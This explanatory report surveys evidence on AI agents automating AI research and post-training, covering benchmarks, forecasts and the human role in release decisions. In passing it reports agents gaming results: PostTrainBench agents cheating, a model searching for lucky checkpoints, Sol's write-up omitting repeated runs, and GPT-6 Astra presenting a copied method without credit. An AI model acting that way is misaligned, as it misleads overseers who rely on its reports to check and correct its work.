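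Newer models didn't match the paper, though they had probably seen it during training. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of the human method that it presented without crediting the source. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text. So agents that can carry out a standard recipe may struggle with a new one, even when they have a written description of it.

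In another test, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished research papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The papers' authors graded the work and rejected both results.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

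*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much better result. It measures one part of research taste, the ability to choose experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. A model proposed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

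Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, the model would typically need about 17. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied greatly between problems. A model's attempt cost $282 on average and an expert's $9,123, including salary. Since December 2025, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so models have mainly become faster at reaching a good result.

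The findings most likely differ because the experts in TasteVal didn't need to invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn classified the solutions that people chose to submit. About 20 per cent tuned a known recipe, 72 per cent combined known parts, and 8 per cent changed one of those parts. None contained a new component, and neither did any of the 540 model solutions they examined. Epoch AI's agents began with a strong method and had to add something to it. An agent that excelled at combining known ideas could beat the experts in TasteVal and still make almost no progress in Epoch AI's test.

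The separate coding agent doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, its efficiency was 0.80 times the experts', compared with 0.84 when it only chose the experiments. The age of the models probably explains some of the difference, since Opus 5.5 is newer than Fable 5 and Sol. Epoch AI has also tried only one human discovery, and another might be easier to find.

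The models in TasteVal did worse without clear feedback. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method from the models. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, either drop could be chance, and the experts had been able to see their scores, which put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison. Similarly, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 machine learning problems on which agents had to devise their own measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

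The models also had trouble telling a real improvement from luck. The best human experts first measured how much a result varied when they repeated it, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. In Epoch AI's test, its predecessor exploited the same kind of variation by searching for checkpoints that happened to score well. A pipeline with nobody watching could spend weeks building on improvements that aren't real.

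Most companies don't need a new method each time they post-train a model. For routine work, TasteVal is probably the better guide, and it suggests that agents could soon choose most of the experiments. Epoch AI's test is more relevant to whether AI can keep improving the methods.

### Forecasts and company plans

Early 2026 forecasts for the routine part of post-training have held up well or proved too cautious. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent on PostTrainBench fairly easily, and agents passed that within five months. They thought getting near 50 per cent would be harder and would probably require reinforcement learning, teaching by stronger models, or new methods. That second forecast is still untested.

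In *ImportAI 449* (2026), also from March, Clark predicted that within two years models would be able to take an objective, find an open model and improve it for that purpose on their own. If the prediction is only about that ability, it had nearly come true already, since PostTrainBench agents did everything except choose the model. Amazon's system did much the same with a larger model. If the prediction is that custom models will appear everywhere without human effort, its deadline is still more than a year away.

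AI companies have described their progress, though they have a commercial interest in sounding advanced. In June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic said that AI could not yet design its own successor without people, but might do so before most institutions are ready. It also said that people make less than 10% of the decisions about its research direction. Anthropic also discusses "closing the loop" in its prospectus for investors. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed all three of its new models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, even though one had post-trained another.

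A small percentage of decisions can have a large effect. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, an agent might make a hundred choices about data and settings while a person makes only the decision to switch methods. That decision would be about 1 per cent of the total and would add as much as 17 points.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI might speed up its own development. Its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo assumed in August 2026 that research taste doubles about every 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. TasteVal suggests 4.6 points. Using that figure moves the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. It also raises from 51 to 88 per cent the chance that better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last.

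These are extrapolations, as Jaffe and Sherburn stress, and they assume that models get better at choosing which problems to work on as fast as they get better at choosing experiments. TasteVal doesn't measure how well models choose problems. The same paper finds slower progress in predicting an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments. Models are about halfway from a simple guess to the best possible prediction, and if the trend continues, they will be nine-tenths of the way there in October 2030.

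Jaffe and Sherburn also use an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues to ask when AI progress could sustain itself. With their figures, it could do so over most of the plausible range if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only under more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget. On this account, automating nine of ten steps could have a much smaller effect than automating all ten.

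CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a July 2025 workshop at which experts disagreed about how far the automation of AI research could go. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that removing one bottleneck can reveal another that nobody had recognised. For example, few people knew how important RL environments would be until developers needed them to train reasoning models.

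### What the tests cover of alignment

Most of these results concern capabilities. None of PostTrainBench's seven benchmarks tests whether a model is honest or refuses dangerous requests. Amazon's system competed on reasoning, and Epoch AI looked for a better general training method. TasteVal includes work on making models resist adversarial prompts, but Jaffe and Sherburn keep the individual problems secret and don't report results for that work separately. The cheating by PostTrainBench agents is discouraging evidence about their own alignment.

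An automated pipeline could neglect alignment without anyone intending it. A developer's post-training has to produce a model that is safe as well as useful, while a PostTrainBench agent has ten hours to raise one score. If nobody makes honesty a goal, the agent has no reason to spend time on it. When people supply several good measures of alignment, agents can improve the scores, as Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did.

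Choosing which alignment research to do is harder to hand over to models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs where experienced researchers held strong views, Fable 5 agreed with them 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with so few pairs, luck could almost explain the difference. The researchers themselves would agree an estimated 77 per cent of the time. They may be wrong about which research will succeed, so a low score doesn't prove that the model's judgement is bad. But there is little evidence in favour of letting Fable 5 set a company's alignment priorities.

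### The last person in the pipeline

The decision to release a powerful model will probably be the last step that still needs a person. A company can usually recover from a mistake at an earlier step, such as choosing the wrong goals. Griffin's argument about tests that are unsafe to run applies most strongly to release, because an AI could not get reliable feedback on this decision from any amount of practice on past releases.

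The decision to release a minor update to a weak model is much easier to automate. A developer could write a program that releases any version that beats the last one on 20 tests and passes every safety check. Nothing technical would stop a company from using the same program for its most powerful model, so companies may automate the decision before it is safe to do so.

People could also stay in the pipeline without contributing much. Sol's write-up in Epoch AI's test didn't mention the repeated runs, so anyone who read only the write-up would have thought the technique worked better than it did. The researchers discovered this by going through the work themselves. A manager who approves a release after reading only an agent's summary wouldn't catch an omission like that, and checking properly takes time.

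That time will stand out more as the other steps speed up. Suppose training a new version takes eight weeks and a careful safety review takes four, so the review is a third of the schedule. If agents cut training to one week and the review still takes four, the review becomes four-fifths of the schedule. A competitor that skips the review can then release five versions in the time the careful company needs for one.
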